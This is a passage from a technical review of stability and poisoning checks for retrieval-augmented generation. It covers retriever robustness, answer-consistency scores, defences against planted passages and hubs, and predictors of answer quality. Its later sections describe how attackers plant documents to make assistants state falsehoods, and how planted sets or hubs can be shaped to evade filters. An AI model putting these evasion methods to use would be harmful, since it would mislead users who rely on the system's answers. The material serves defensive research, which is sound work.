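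BGE and the other retrievers in that study are small or old by current standards. Li and colleagues tested eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the relative drop in nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit to relevant passages near the top. The newer models handled misspellings much better. On the web-search questions of MS MARCO, one misspelled word per question lowered the score of Contriever, a 2022 retriever, by about 42%. Three general-purpose retrievers built on language models lost only 6 to 12%. But two retrievers trained for questions that need reasoning lost about 27%, so a large underlying model does not guarantee stability.

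Replacing one word with a synonym still lowered every model's performance on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20%. On HotpotQA, paraphrasing lowered performance by only about 3%. Li and colleagues suggest that length explains part of the difference, since MS MARCO questions average 6 words and HotpotQA questions 17.6, and one changed word matters less in a long question. If so, short queries, which people often type into search boxes, would be the most worth testing.

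The effects of the other two changes depended on the model. Swapping two words barely affected Contriever on NQ (about 3%) but hurt several of the newer retrievers more. BGE-M3, a later relative of BGE, lost about 20% on NQ when common words were removed, although no model lost more than 10% from this change on MS MARCO. A retriever can therefore look stable under one kind of variant and unstable under another, so designers have to choose variants that resemble what their users type.

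Li and colleagues also looked for properties of a retriever that predict its stability. For changes of spelling and wording, the clearest predictor was how evenly the retriever's embeddings spread over all directions, which a designer can measure before anyone asks a question. But training a model to spread its embeddings more evenly did not make it consistently more robust. In the one model family they compared, larger models tended to be more stable.

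Some of these drops are larger than they should be, because the variants did not always keep the meaning. One program produced "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which no one would write, by replacing "come" with a near neighbour from a list of word vectors or a thesaurus. Perçin and colleagues produced their vaguer questions by instructing GPT-4o to make the originals unclear to answer, for example by turning "rapper" into "artist". Returning different passages for a vaguer question is arguably correct.

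### What a changed set means

The same difficulty affects a live check. Low overlap may mean that the evidence is fragile, which is a reason to distrust the answer. But it can also occur because the passages are interchangeable or the variant query has a different meaning, and neither of these is a reason for distrust.

The ten newsletters that print the office address are interchangeable. If rewording the query keeps three of the five retrieved newsletters and replaces the other two, the overlap is 3/7, the same as for the leave question, even though every passage gives the same address. Removing duplicates before comparing the sets would help here, but not where many differently worded passages support the same answer, which is common for well-known facts.

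Even for the leave question, an overlap of 0.43 counts only how many passages changed, so the new set could be better or worse than the original. The rewording might keep the three current-policy passages and replace both old ones with current ones, which would improve the set. Or it might keep both old passages and one current one and add two more old ones, so that four passages have the wrong number and only one has the right number.

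Variants that change a question's meaning also cause false alarms. For example, a question about King, a character in the *Tekken* video games, might be reworded to ask about "the King of Tekken", which may refer to someone else, such as the winner of a tournament. A system can filter out bad variants by checking that their embeddings are close to the original's, but this filter is weak. In tests by Perçin and colleagues, the redundant questions had the embeddings furthest from the originals, but in many cases they did less harm than the vaguer or misspelled ones.

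Perçin and colleagues also measured the change in recall and the change in whether the output contained the expected answer for each variant, then correlated the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that the changes were perfectly proportional, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Across all the combinations of retriever, model and kind of change, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 on NQ and from 0.04 to 0.38 on BioASQ. Even at the highest correlation, changes in retrieval accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the answers.

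Part of the reason is that rewording a question also affects the model that reads it. For BGE with Llama 3.1 on BioASQ, the correlation between retrieval and answers was only 0.05 when questions contained redundant detail. The correlation was 0.35 when the comparison used the model's results with the correct passages supplied, which retrieval could not have affected. A runtime check avoids this problem if it uses the reworded questions only for searching and gives the model the original question.

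These correlations are still discouraging for set overlap. Recall takes account of which passages are relevant, information a live system doesn't have. If changes in recall are only weakly or moderately related to changes in the answer, plain overlap will probably not do better. The experiments also tested only whether answers changed along with retrieval, so they don't show whether the original answer was more likely to be wrong when the set was unstable, which is what a check has to predict.

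### Predicting retrieval quality from variants

Search engineers have worked longer on a related problem, query performance prediction, which is estimating how good a list of results is without relevance judgements. One standard predictor, NQC, uses only the spread of the top scores from one search. In *RAQG-QPP*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested how much NQC improves when a system also applies it to the results of related queries.

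Their method first looks for variants in a log of more than 800,000 real search queries. Finding the nearest queries directly can go wrong: for "how are some sharks warm blooded", the top match asks whether snakes are warm-blooded. The method therefore takes a passage known to be relevant to each match, uses that passage to search the log again, and so reaches further queries, some of them about sharks. A language model (Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters) can then use the best of these as examples and write new variants. The final prediction combines the original query's score φ(Q) with a weighted sum of the variants' scores:

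(1 − λ) φ(Q) + λ Σ w(Q′) φ(Q′)

The weight w(Q′) depends on the rank-biased overlap between the results for the variant Q′ and those for the original query, and λ sets how much the variants count as a whole.

In the direct test, a variant that brings back different passages is evidence of instability. This formula instead treats the low overlap as evidence that the variant has drifted, and so gives the variant little weight. Both readings are reasonable, and overlap alone is not enough to determine which one is right for a given query.

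Tian and colleagues tested the method on 97 web-search queries with thorough relevance judgements. They used Kendall's τ to compare the predicted order of the queries, from worst to best results, with the true order. A τ of 1 means the orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. For a keyword search followed by a neural reranker, NQC alone reached 0.17 when predicting the quality of the first hundred results. One variant from the log raised this to 0.40, and five generated variants raised it to 0.44. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.44 means the predictor orders 72% of query pairs correctly, compared with 58% for NQC alone.

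A RAG system usually needs only the first few results and often finds them with a dense retriever. Predictions were much worse under those conditions. With a dense first stage and the quality of the top ten results as the target, this formula's best τ with any of the variants tested was 0.13, which means it put about 56% of pairs in the right order. On one of the two dense pipelines, a separately trained predictor reached a τ of 0.14 with variants and 0.22 without them. On later test queries, with a different collection and a keyword first stage, the method reached about 0.29 for the first hundred results. More variants did not help there, and one was often better than five.

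The failures show how sensitive such a method is to the choice of variant. For "is caffeine a narcotic", the generated variant asked about caffeine's effects on the nervous system and left out the word "narcotic". Another variant replaced "shebang", the name for the first line of a script, with the symbols "#!". The meaning was the same, but the search got worse because most of the relevant passages used the word "shebang".

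### Comparing answers instead of passages

A system can avoid much of this ambiguity by generating an answer for each variant and comparing the answers. The difference between two sets of newsletters no longer matters if both produce the same address. It does matter when two sets of leave passages produce different numbers, because the number is what the employee wants to know.

*CQC-RAG* (2026) describes one such system, which rewrites the query in several ways, obtains a candidate answer from each version and selects the final answer by its consistency across them. This extends self-consistency, an earlier method that asks a model the same question repeatedly and takes the most frequent answer, on the theory that correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If the passages stay the same, misleading evidence can make the model repeat one wrong answer, but rewritten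 queries may retrieve different evidence.

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, apply this idea to systems that search several times while they work towards an answer. Their method, R2C, first lets the system answer normally and records each step. It then returns to a step in that record, makes one change and lets the system continue to a new answer. It chooses the change at random from three:

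- It rewords the search query but keeps the reasoning that led to it.
- It tells the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful or misleading and to write a new query.
- It goes to the last step and makes the model check whether its answer meets the requirements of the question.

After B such runs, the confidence in the original answer r is the share of new answers r_b that agree with it:

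C = (number of runs with r_b = r) / B

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five systems and three datasets, where its AUROC averaged 82%. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one, so guessing would give 50%. R2C improved on the best earlier methods by more than 5% on average, and using it to decide when to abstain improved the accuracy of those decisions by about 5%. It also retrieved 25 distinct documents per question, compared with 16 for the other methods, which may explain part of the gain.

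This is much stronger evidence than the results for overlap, because the target is whether the answer is correct. But R2C measures the uncertainty of the whole system without separating its sources. The three changes affect the model's reasoning as well as its searches, so a low score doesn't show that retrieval was unstable. This hardly matters when deciding whether to show an answer, but it does when choosing a remedy, because a wider search won't fix a model that misinterprets good passages.

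Agreement also fails when retrieval is stable but wrong. If the old leave policy fills the top-k set under every wording, every run will give the old number and the confidence will be 1.

### What the extra runs cost

The signals from a single search add almost nothing to the cost of a query. Every test in this section adds searches, and most also add calls to a language model:

| Test | Extra searches | Extra language-model calls |
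|---|---|---|
| Boundary margin | none | none |
| n noisy copies of the query vector | n | none |
| n paraphrases | n | 1, if one call writes them all |
| Tian and colleagues, n generated variants | n, plus searches of the query log | 1 |
| Soudani and colleagues, B runs | up to several per run | at least one per run |

Searches can run in parallel, so paraphrasing adds a delay of roughly one language model call plus one search. The call is probably slower than the search, although a small model that only rewrites a sentence should be faster than the GPT-4o detector that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested. The repeated searches can also take less computation than the original. Tian and colleagues ran their variants through plain BM25. Their best result with one variant from the log was 0.40, and it fell to 0.25 when they used the full pipeline with the neural reranker instead.

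R2C takes the most computation because each run may include several searches and rounds of reasoning. It needed about three runs to match earlier methods that used ten, and it generated about 2.5 times fewer tokens. However, three runs allow only four possible scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and can miss moderate instability. If each changed run has a one-in-five chance of giving a different answer, three independent runs will all agree with the original about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and ten runs will do so about 11% of the time.

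A system can run fewer searches by repeating the search only when the boundary margin is small. If near ties are as unusual as the lower-dimension estimate suggests, it would repeat the search for only about one query in nine. However, it would miss questions that have a large margin but whose retrieved passages still change under a paraphrase.

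## Signals from the retrieved passages themselves, and planted documents

A check has to compare the retrieved passages with one another to find out whether they disagree, as the current and old policies do in the leave question. Repeating the search doesn't reveal this. Most checks that compare passages come from security research, where the aim is to find passages that an attacker has planted.

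### Evidence graphs

Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, builds a graph for each answer to measure how coherent a set of passages is. The nodes are the question, each passage, and each answer sentence longer than ten tokens. A small embedding model turns every node into a vector. An edge joins two passages, the question and a passage, or a passage and an answer sentence if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.4.

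Shen computes five features from the graph:

- Coverage is the share of answer sentences with an edge to at least one passage.
- Support density is the share of the passages that an answer sentence has edges to, averaged over the sentences.
- Cross-evidence agreement is the average similarity along the edges between passages.
- Connectivity is the share of answer sentences that some path of edges links to the question.
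- Isolation is the share of answer sentences with no edges. It always equals 1 minus coverage, so it adds no information.

A combined score is the sum of coverage, support density and connectivity, minus isolation, all divided by 3. Suppose the leave assistant writes three sentences. Two of them each have edges to four of the five passages, and the third has none. Coverage and connectivity are both 0.67 (if the passages also link to the question), support density is 0.53 and isolation is 0.33, so the score is 0.51. The third sentence lowers the score because nothing in the passages resembles it.

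Only one of the five features, cross-evidence agreement, is available before the model starts writing. The other four need the finished answer, so the check can block or label an answer, but if the evidence is poor, the system has to search and write again.

Shen tested the features on 5,767 answers from six language models to 989 questions. Human annotators had marked any text that the passages did not support. A classifier trained on all five features reached an AUROC of 0.556 on the test answers, barely better than guessing, and coverage alone reached 0.589.

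The result was weak partly because the score worked as intended for only some models. Supported answers scored slightly higher than unsupported ones for the three Llama-2 models, but slightly lower for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. Shen attributes this to differences in the models' errors. When asked about a message on a device running Tizen, Llama-2-13B mentioned a SIM card that was not in any passage, so its sentences had no edges. When asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard, GPT-4 added an unsupported step but kept close to the wording of the passages, and its answer got the maximum score of 1.

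That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained unsupported text, which would be about six of its 146 test answers. The reversal also disappears at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, where supported answers scored higher for all six models. Shen treats this as a breakdown of the pattern, because most answer sentences have no edges at such high thresholds. It could also mean that a threshold of 0.4 is too low for answers that borrow the passages' wording, since a sentence then gets an edge just for being on the same subject.

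Reversing the score for the GPT and Mistral models raised the pooled AUROC to 0.669. Within each group, however, the score was close to chance (0.524 for Llama-2 and 0.509 for the others). The gain must therefore come from comparing answers across the groups, and error rates vary widely between models, from 4.4% to 51.2%.

### Similar passages can contradict each other

A graph of this kind would also help little with the leave question. "Employees may carry over five days" and "Employees may carry over ten days" differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably almost identical. The graph would link the old policy to the new one as if they strongly agreed.

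Finding the contradiction requires a natural language inference model, which classifies one text as supporting another, contradicting it or doing neither. Shen recommends this kind of model for fluent answers that stay close to the evidence. Checking every pair among k passages takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five passages and 45 for ten. Discern-and-Answer (Hong et al., 2024) either trains a model to pick out conflicting passages or prompts the language model to do so. Determining which side of a conflict is right is harder than detecting the conflict.

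### Planted passages

Poisoning means adding passages to a collection to steer the system's answers. The attacker needs only a way to get text into a source the system indexes, such as a public wiki, a support ticket or a shared folder. The planted text has to be close enough to a question for the search to return it, and has to support the answer the attacker wants. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a single document made Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently state false facts.

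Researchers measure the damage from planted documents as an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the answer contains the attacker's chosen falsehood. They usually count an answer as accurate if it contains the correct text, so an answer that contains both the correct text and the falsehood counts as accurate and as a successful attack.

Defences against poisoning differ mainly in what they assume about the planted passages.

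**RobustRAG**, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then aggregates the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only its own answer, so the method works as long as planted passages are a minority. It needs a language model call for every passage. It probably also lowers accuracy on questions that need two passages, because the model never sees them together.

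**TrustRAG** (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first clusters the passages to find suspiciously similar groups, then compares the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge. The second step can help with questions about well-known facts, but it helps little with questions about one company's leave rules.

**RAGSentinel** also assumes an honest majority, but compares passages instead of answers. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, describe a method with these steps:

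1. A separate encoder reads the question alone, then the question with each passage. The difference between the two vectors represents the passage's effect.
2. The method keeps the coordinates that respond most to the passages and shortens unusually long vectors.
3. It subtracts the average vector, which removes what the passages have in common, mainly their topic.
4. It finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A few extreme vectors move this point much less than they would move an average.
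5. It scores each passage by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, and passes the closest ones to the model, at most half of the set (rounded up, so three of five).

Quan and colleagues prove that the method returns only honest passages when planted passages make up less than half of the set, the honest vectors point in similar directions, and every planted vector is clearly separated from every honest one. The gap must also be wide enough to contain the filter's cutoff. A defender would want to know whether planted passages can be distinguished from honest ones, but the separation condition largely assumes that they can. It excludes any false passage that affects the encoder in nearly the same way as a true one.

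**RAGDefender** (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*) assumes the opposite, that planted passages resemble each other because they all support the same false claim. It first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it splits the retrieved set into two clusters and finds the set's five most characteristic words. If most passages contain more than half of those words, it counts the larger cluster as planted, and otherwise the smaller. It then removes that many passages, starting with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs. Because each cluster has at least one member, it removes at least one passage even from a clean set.

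**GuardRAG** looks for tight clusters too. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten passages instead of five, and remove near-duplicates with a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more. The program then records each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets the clustering threshold in the middle of the largest gap. If the threshold comes out too high, it skips clustering. Otherwise it scores every cluster of three or more passages by

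relevance × log(size + 1) / average distance from the cluster's centre

and deletes the cluster with the highest score.

In one example, the question asks what a football federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five planted passages say "World's Best Defender", and one genuine passage gives the right answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper". Each planted passage is at most 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while each of the other five passages is at least 0.61 from its nearest neighbour. The threshold falls between those values, so the five planted passages form a cluster. After the program deletes that cluster, the model answers correctly.

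### What the filters gain and cost

The table gives one result for each filter. The first three rows come from the same test, in which Quan and colleagues ran their own method and two rival methods with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions. The RAGDefender row uses Gemini on the same dataset, and the GuardRAG row uses Llama-2-13B on HotpotQA.

| Filter | Suspect passages | Planted in the test | Attack success | Accuracy on clean data | Tested by |
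|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | those whose answer is in the minority | 1 of 10 | 40% → 11% | 71% → 64% | Quan and colleagues |
| TrustRAG | tight clusters, and conflicts with the model's knowledge | 1 of 10 | 40% → 18% | 71% → 76% | Quan and colleagues |
| RAGSentinel | outliers | 1 of 10 | 40% → 4% | 71% → 69% | Quan and colleagues |
| RAGDefender | tight clusters | 4 for each honest one | 89% → 2% | 2% drop | Kim and colleagues |
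| GuardRAG | tight clusters of 3 or more | 5 of 10 | 77% → 6% | 90% with the filter, no figure without it | Jiao and colleagues |

All five reduce attacks, but the accuracy they lose on clean data varies more than one row each can show. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, RAGSentinel lowered clean accuracy by 0 to 15 percentage points, 6 on average. The largest loss was on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell from 76% to 61%. A likely reason is that the filter discards at least five of the ten passages whether or not any are planted. On HotpotQA, where questions need several passages, RobustRAG lost even more, 16 to 21 points depending on the model.

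A lower attack success rate also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions under attack, RAGSentinel had a lower attack success rate than TrustRAG (3% against 9%), but only 68% of its answers were correct, compared with 80% for TrustRAG. Accuracy probably matters more to a user than the attack success rate.

The number of planted passages matters as much as the method. When Jiao and colleagues planted three passages among ten, RobustRAG reduced attack success on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B from 74% to 33%. With five planted, legitimate passages were no longer a majority, and RobustRAG reduced attack success only from 77% to 62%. In the RAGDefender test, where planted passages outnumbered the rest four to one, 69% of attacks succeeded against RobustRAG and 24% against Discern-and-Answer.

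The filters also differ in speed. Quan and colleagues measured about half a second per question without a defence, one second with RAGSentinel and roughly three with RobustRAG or TrustRAG. RAGDefender needs no extra model calls and took about 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Outlier or cluster

RAGSentinel treats a retrieved passage as suspect when it differs from the others, while RAGDefender and GuardRAG treat passages as suspect when they are similar to each other. Given the same set, RAGSentinel can therefore remove the passages that the other two keep and keep the ones they remove.

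Take the five leave passages, and suppose that the three current ones form one cluster and the two old ones another. RAGSentinel keeps three of the five passages, most likely the current ones, and the employee gets the right number. The rule GuardRAG uses would delete the current policy, because its three passages form the only cluster large enough to qualify. That would leave the model with the two old passages and the wrong number. (In practice GuardRAG would first fetch five more passages, and the two policies might merge into one cluster, in which case it would delete both.)

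Suppose the company changed the rule yesterday, and one new notice competes with nine passages from older documents. The notice is true but an outlier, so RAGSentinel would probably drop it, and RobustRAG would outvote it. The proof gives no protection here, because most of the passages are out of date, even though none was planted. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong filtering decision can give users a confidently wrong answer with no visible sign of failure.

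The reverse mistake, removing honest sources because they agree, has been easier to demonstrate. Jiao and colleagues ran GuardRAG on clean data in three versions:

| Clean data | Accuracy | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90% | 11.4% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 90% | 27.2% |
| With paraphrases of correct passages | 72% | 35.6% |

Copies did no harm because the program keeps only one of each before it clusters. The ten newsletters that print the same office address would therefore probably be safe if their text is nearly identical. Ten differently worded pages that all give the right address would be at risk, even though independent agreement is normally a good reason to believe a claim.

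Jiao and colleagues also describe a case where the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The search returned five planted passages naming Montgomery County, four genuine ones about Lehigh County and an apartment listing. All nine passages about the county fell into a single cluster, which GuardRAG deleted, leaving the model with only the apartment listing. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from what it had learned in training. It would not have had such knowledge for a question about a private company's leave policy.

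RAGDefender's small loss on clean data is less reassuring because of how the test sets were built. For single-fact questions, each set contained one passage with the answer and several that were only loosely related, so honest passages had little chance to agree. On the web-search dataset MS MARCO, the average cosine similarity was 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among honest ones. The difference would not be as clear in a company archive with several versions of each policy.

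Much of the disagreement between the two approaches comes from how many planted passages each assumes. RAGSentinel's main tests used one planted passage in ten. With two, it held attack success below 14%, but from about four onwards wrong answers outnumbered right ones, slightly before clean passages lost their majority. GuardRAG ignores clusters smaller than three, so one or two planted passages can pass untouched. In a live system, the number of planted passages is unknown, so there is no way to tell which method suits a given question.

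A stability check could have the model answer once with the suspicious passages and once without them, and treat the evidence as unstable if the answer changes. This design suggestion is untested and would require one more model call. Choosing between the two answers would still require outside information, such as who wrote each passage, when they wrote it, and whether the sources are independent.

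### Hubs

The filters described so far protect one question at a time. A hub, an item that many different queries retrieve, can affect thousands. Hubs arise naturally in high-dimensional data, partly because of the same concentration of distances that narrows margins, but an attacker can also create one. Habler and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a single planted item became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 image searches.

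A hub is a passage that appears in many retrieved sets, so a single set gives little sign that it contains one. The Adversarial Hubness Detector therefore scans the whole index. It runs up to 10,000 sample queries, half of them random items from the collection and half the centres of clusters, and records the 20 items nearest to each query. Each appearance adds to an item's score, with higher ranks and closer matches adding more. The detector then measures how far each score lies above the median, in units of the median absolute deviation, which extreme items barely affect.

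A second signal is how widely an item's appearances are spread across topics. A passage about leave should turn up mainly for questions about leave. Habler and colleagues measure this spread with entropy, scaled from 0 for a single topic to 1 for an even spread over all topics. Planted general-purpose hubs scored 0.92.

The scanner's results are reported by alert budget, the share of items that a person has to inspect. On two collections of about 5,000 images each, a budget of 0.2% meant inspecting ten items, which included nine of the ten planted hubs (90% recall). Doubling the budget caught all ten, but half of the alerts were then false. On a collection of financial texts, the scanner ranked all five planted hubs highest.

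Hubs aimed at a single subject are harder to find. Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless general hubs. The general hubs filled the alert budget, so the scan caught none of the planted ones. When they restricted the sample queries to the targeted subject, the scan caught all ten. To get that benefit, an operator would have to repeat the scan for each subject or already suspect which one was targeted.

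Even when there is no attack, a budget of 0.1% sends 1,000 of a million clean web passages to a reviewer. None of the clean passages scored above 10, while planted hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17, which suggests that a fixed cutoff could remove most of this work. But the planted hubs' scores came from other collections and embedding models.

A system can also test each document before adding it to the index. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, compare a new document with 5,571 sentinel queries and count how many would place it among their top ten results. They set the limit at about four queries, which stops 1% of ordinary documents. In their main tests, this gate caught all the planted general-purpose hubs and at least 92% of the effective planted hubs aimed at a single subject. It made adding a document take about 3% longer. It also stopped 86%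 of natural hubs, such as honest texts that many questions retrieve. The count cannot separate these from planted hubs, because many queries retrieve both.

The three kinds of check therefore run at different times:

| When it runs | Checks |
|---|---|
| When a document enters the collection | Pathak and Sharma's gate |
| Periodically, over the whole index | Adversarial Hubness Detector |
| On every query, before the answer | RAGSentinel, RAGDefender, GuardRAG |
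| On every query, using one or more generated answers | RobustRAG, Evidence Graph Consistency |

A runtime check can still use the results of a scan. If the system stores a hub score with each passage, looking it up during a query takes almost no time. Habler and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the similarity scores of flagged items, which lowers their rank without deleting them.

### Coordinated groups

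A gate that looks for hubs offers little protection against a group of documents that are each relevant to only one question. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested this case against their own gate. Ten planted documents took all ten places for the targeted question, and the gate admitted every one. A 7-billion-parameter language model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted questions.

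Examining documents together did not reliably identify planted ones, because a batch of planted documents about one narrow question can have the same geometry as an honest upload about a niche subject. The best classifier that Pathak and Sharma trained on information available at upload caught 4.2% of attacks when it could block at most 1% of honest documents. They also prove a limit on any filter that uses only the documents and a fixed set of reference queries. The limit does not apply to checks on the source's identity, which use additional information.

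A detector that could also observe users' actual queries caught all the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. This strongly supports checking at query time as well as at upload. It doesn't fix filters that rely on a majority, though, because, as Pathak and Sharma point out for RobustRAG, there is no majority of clean passages to recover when planted documents fill the whole top-k set.

### Attackers who adapt to the check

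An attacker who knows how a filter works can try to avoid the pattern it looks for. The table separates the adaptations that researchers have tested from those that are only inferred.

| Adaptation | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passages made less alike | RAGDefender | Tested: attack success 97% → 15% |
| Planted passages split into two groups | GuardRAG | Tested: 76% → 6% |
| Several groups, each with a different falsehood | RAGDefender | Tested: 99% → 18% |
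| Passages chosen with feedback from the filter | GuardRAG | Tested: 77% → 23% |
| Passages aimed at single steps of the calculation | RAGSentinel | Tested: up to 11% on HotpotQA with the filter |
| Passages that instruct the model to refuse | RAGDefender | Tested: 3% with the filter |
| Hubs designed to escape the scanner | Adversarial Hubness Detector | Not tested |
| A planted set that looks stable | Margin, paraphrase and agreement checks | Inference only |
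| Labels or refusals provoked through the check | Any check that reacts to conflict | Inference only |

The filters still help in every tested case, but how much they help depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In the strongest attack on GuardRAG, which used feedback from the filter, attack success was almost four times as high as with a simple split into two groups, and accuracy fell to 64%. The RAGSentinel tests gave the attacker a description of the method but no access to the encoder, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who can query the encoder.

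An attacker may not need any special effort to make a retrieved set look stable. In the version of their attack that worked directly on embeddings, Pathak and Sharma's planted documents had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the question, while a genuine passage needed only about 0.68 to enter the top ten. If planted passages fill the set, the boundary margin is the gap between them and the best genuine passage, which is probably far wider than the 0.002 in the leave question. Small rewordings of the question would then retrieve the same passages, and repeated runs would produce the same false answer.

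Hubs have a similar effect. Habler and colleagues found that adding noise to their queries changed the retrieval counts of their strongest planted hubs by less than 4%. Their scanner treats that steadiness as evidence against an item, whereas a check that repeats the search would treat it as evidence in the item's favour. A stability check therefore shouldn't be the only defence for a collection that outsiders can write to.

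The opposite attack aims to make correct answers unavailable. If a system labels or refuses every answer whose passages conflict, anyone who can add one contradictory document may be able to discredit a correct answer without having to make the model give a false one. A filter can also contribute to this. If planted passages cluster with legitimate ones, as happened by accident in the Macungie example, GuardRAG removes both, and its prompt instructs the model to say "I don't know" when it cannot find an answer.

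Kim and colleagues tested planted passages that tell the model to refuse, which is the nearest equivalent to an attack that deliberately triggers the check. RAGDefender removed most of these passages because they were so alike. But they act on the model, not on the check, so the result doesn't carry over to an attack on the check. The usual measure, attack success rate, would also miss such an attack because it counts only answers that contain the attacker's chosen falsehood. A system that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

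## How well the signals predict wrong answers, and where to set the threshold

The signals described so far measure properties of the retrieved passages, but the decision to answer, label or refuse depends on whether the answer is likely to be wrong. The closest evidence comes from research on predicting answer quality from the top score, the spread of scores, the closeness of the passages and the language model's confidence. Most of these predictions are better than chance but weak.

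### Useful passages and correct answers

A correct answer does not prove that the passages helped, because the model may have known it already. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore predict two quantities. One is the quality of the answer, which they measure with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well its words match the expected answer. The other is the utility of the passages:

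utility = quality with the passages − quality without them

A passage can have negative utility. When asked who won the most NBA MVP awards, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without any passages, but it answered incorrectly after reading a relevant passage that mentioned a player's record six awards without naming him.

Low predicted quality is a reason to label the answer or refuse, while low predicted utility is a reason to give the passages less weight, since the model would do as well or better without them. For the leave question, the two predictions are nearly the same because the model could hardly answer it without passages.

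The researchers tested the predictions on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that read two passages per question. They searched Wikipedia three ways: with BM25, with BM25 and a neural reranker, and with a dense retriever called E5. They scored each predictor by Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings; it is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. As a rough guide, for bell-shaped data a ρ of 0.3 means the predictor puts about 60% of pairs in the right order, and 0.4 means about 64%.

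The top similarity score correlated with answer quality at ρ = 0.16 to 0.23, depending on the search method. NQC, which uses the spread of the top scores, had a ρ of 0.06 with BM25 and 0.12 with E5, but −0.13 with the reranker. After a designer adds a reranker, a threshold on NQC could therefore flag the better answers instead of the worse ones. The best single result was a ρ of 0.30, for a measure of how tightly the embeddings of the question and its passages fit together. The boundary margin was not among the predictors.

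Combining predictors helped. The table gives the range of ρ over the three search methods:

| Signals used | Utility of the passages | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five predictors from the search results | 0.20–0.22 | 0.25–0.30 |
| All signals available before the answer | 0.21–0.24 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Answer perplexity alone | 0.14–0.15 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Everything | 0.25–0.26 | 0.37–0.40 |

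Answer perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words of its own answer. The signals available before the answer include a similar measure for the passages. They also include estimates of the passages' readability and general quality, but these estimates added little.

So even the full combination orders fewer than two thirds of the pairs correctly, and it needs a finished answer. Predictions made before the answer matter more for most stability checks, but they got worse as the number of passages rose from two to ten. Answer perplexity became more accurate over the same range, until the other signals added little to it. These results come from one model and one dataset. Tian and colleagues conclude that the predictors must be more precise before a system can use them to adjust its context for each question.

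### Predictions during a longer search

In *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) interrupted two agentic systems after every search round and made them answer immediately, to find out what a check could predict between rounds. They call the quality of this interim answer the partial quality, and its change since the previous round the partial utility.

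Most search rounds changed nothing. Improvements usually came early, and the answer then stayed about as good. When searching did harm, quality often dropped sharply in the first rounds and later rounds usually failed to restore it, so letting an agent search again does not reliably fix a bad start.

The researchers then predicted partial quality and partial utility from the record of the search so far. They used retrieval scores, the overlap between successive result lists, the similarity between successive pieces of reasoning, and small models trained on the text of each round. For partial quality, the best correlation was 0.44 for a system called Search-R1, which accounts for about 19% of the variation, and 0.40 for another called R1-Searcher. For partial utility, no correlation was above about 0.32. Partial utility is harder to predict because it depends on two answers.

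The model's confidence in its interim answer was a much less dependable signal than these figures suggest. On its own, it correlated with partial quality at about 0.35 in Search-R1 but only about 0.1 in R1-Searcher, although both systems use the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Designers therefore have to retest a confidence signal when they change how a model searches, even if they keep the same base model.

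Tian and colleagues also used the predictions to stop Search-R1 early. It stops at once if predicted quality and utility are both high. If both later fall below their thresholds, it stops and returns the earliest answer it had predicted to be good. One setting reduced the average number of rounds by 11%, from 3.21 to 2.86, and kept 97.6% of the answer quality. Weak predictions can be good enough here, because continuing by mistake usually only takes extra time. Refusing to answer because of an equally weak prediction could withhold a correct answer.

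### Uncertainty scores that passages mislead

Many uncertainty scores were developed for models that answer without retrieval. A common method is to sample several answers to one question and measure how much they differ in meaning. Semantic entropy, for example, is computed by grouping the answers by meaning, and it is high when they are spread across several groups.

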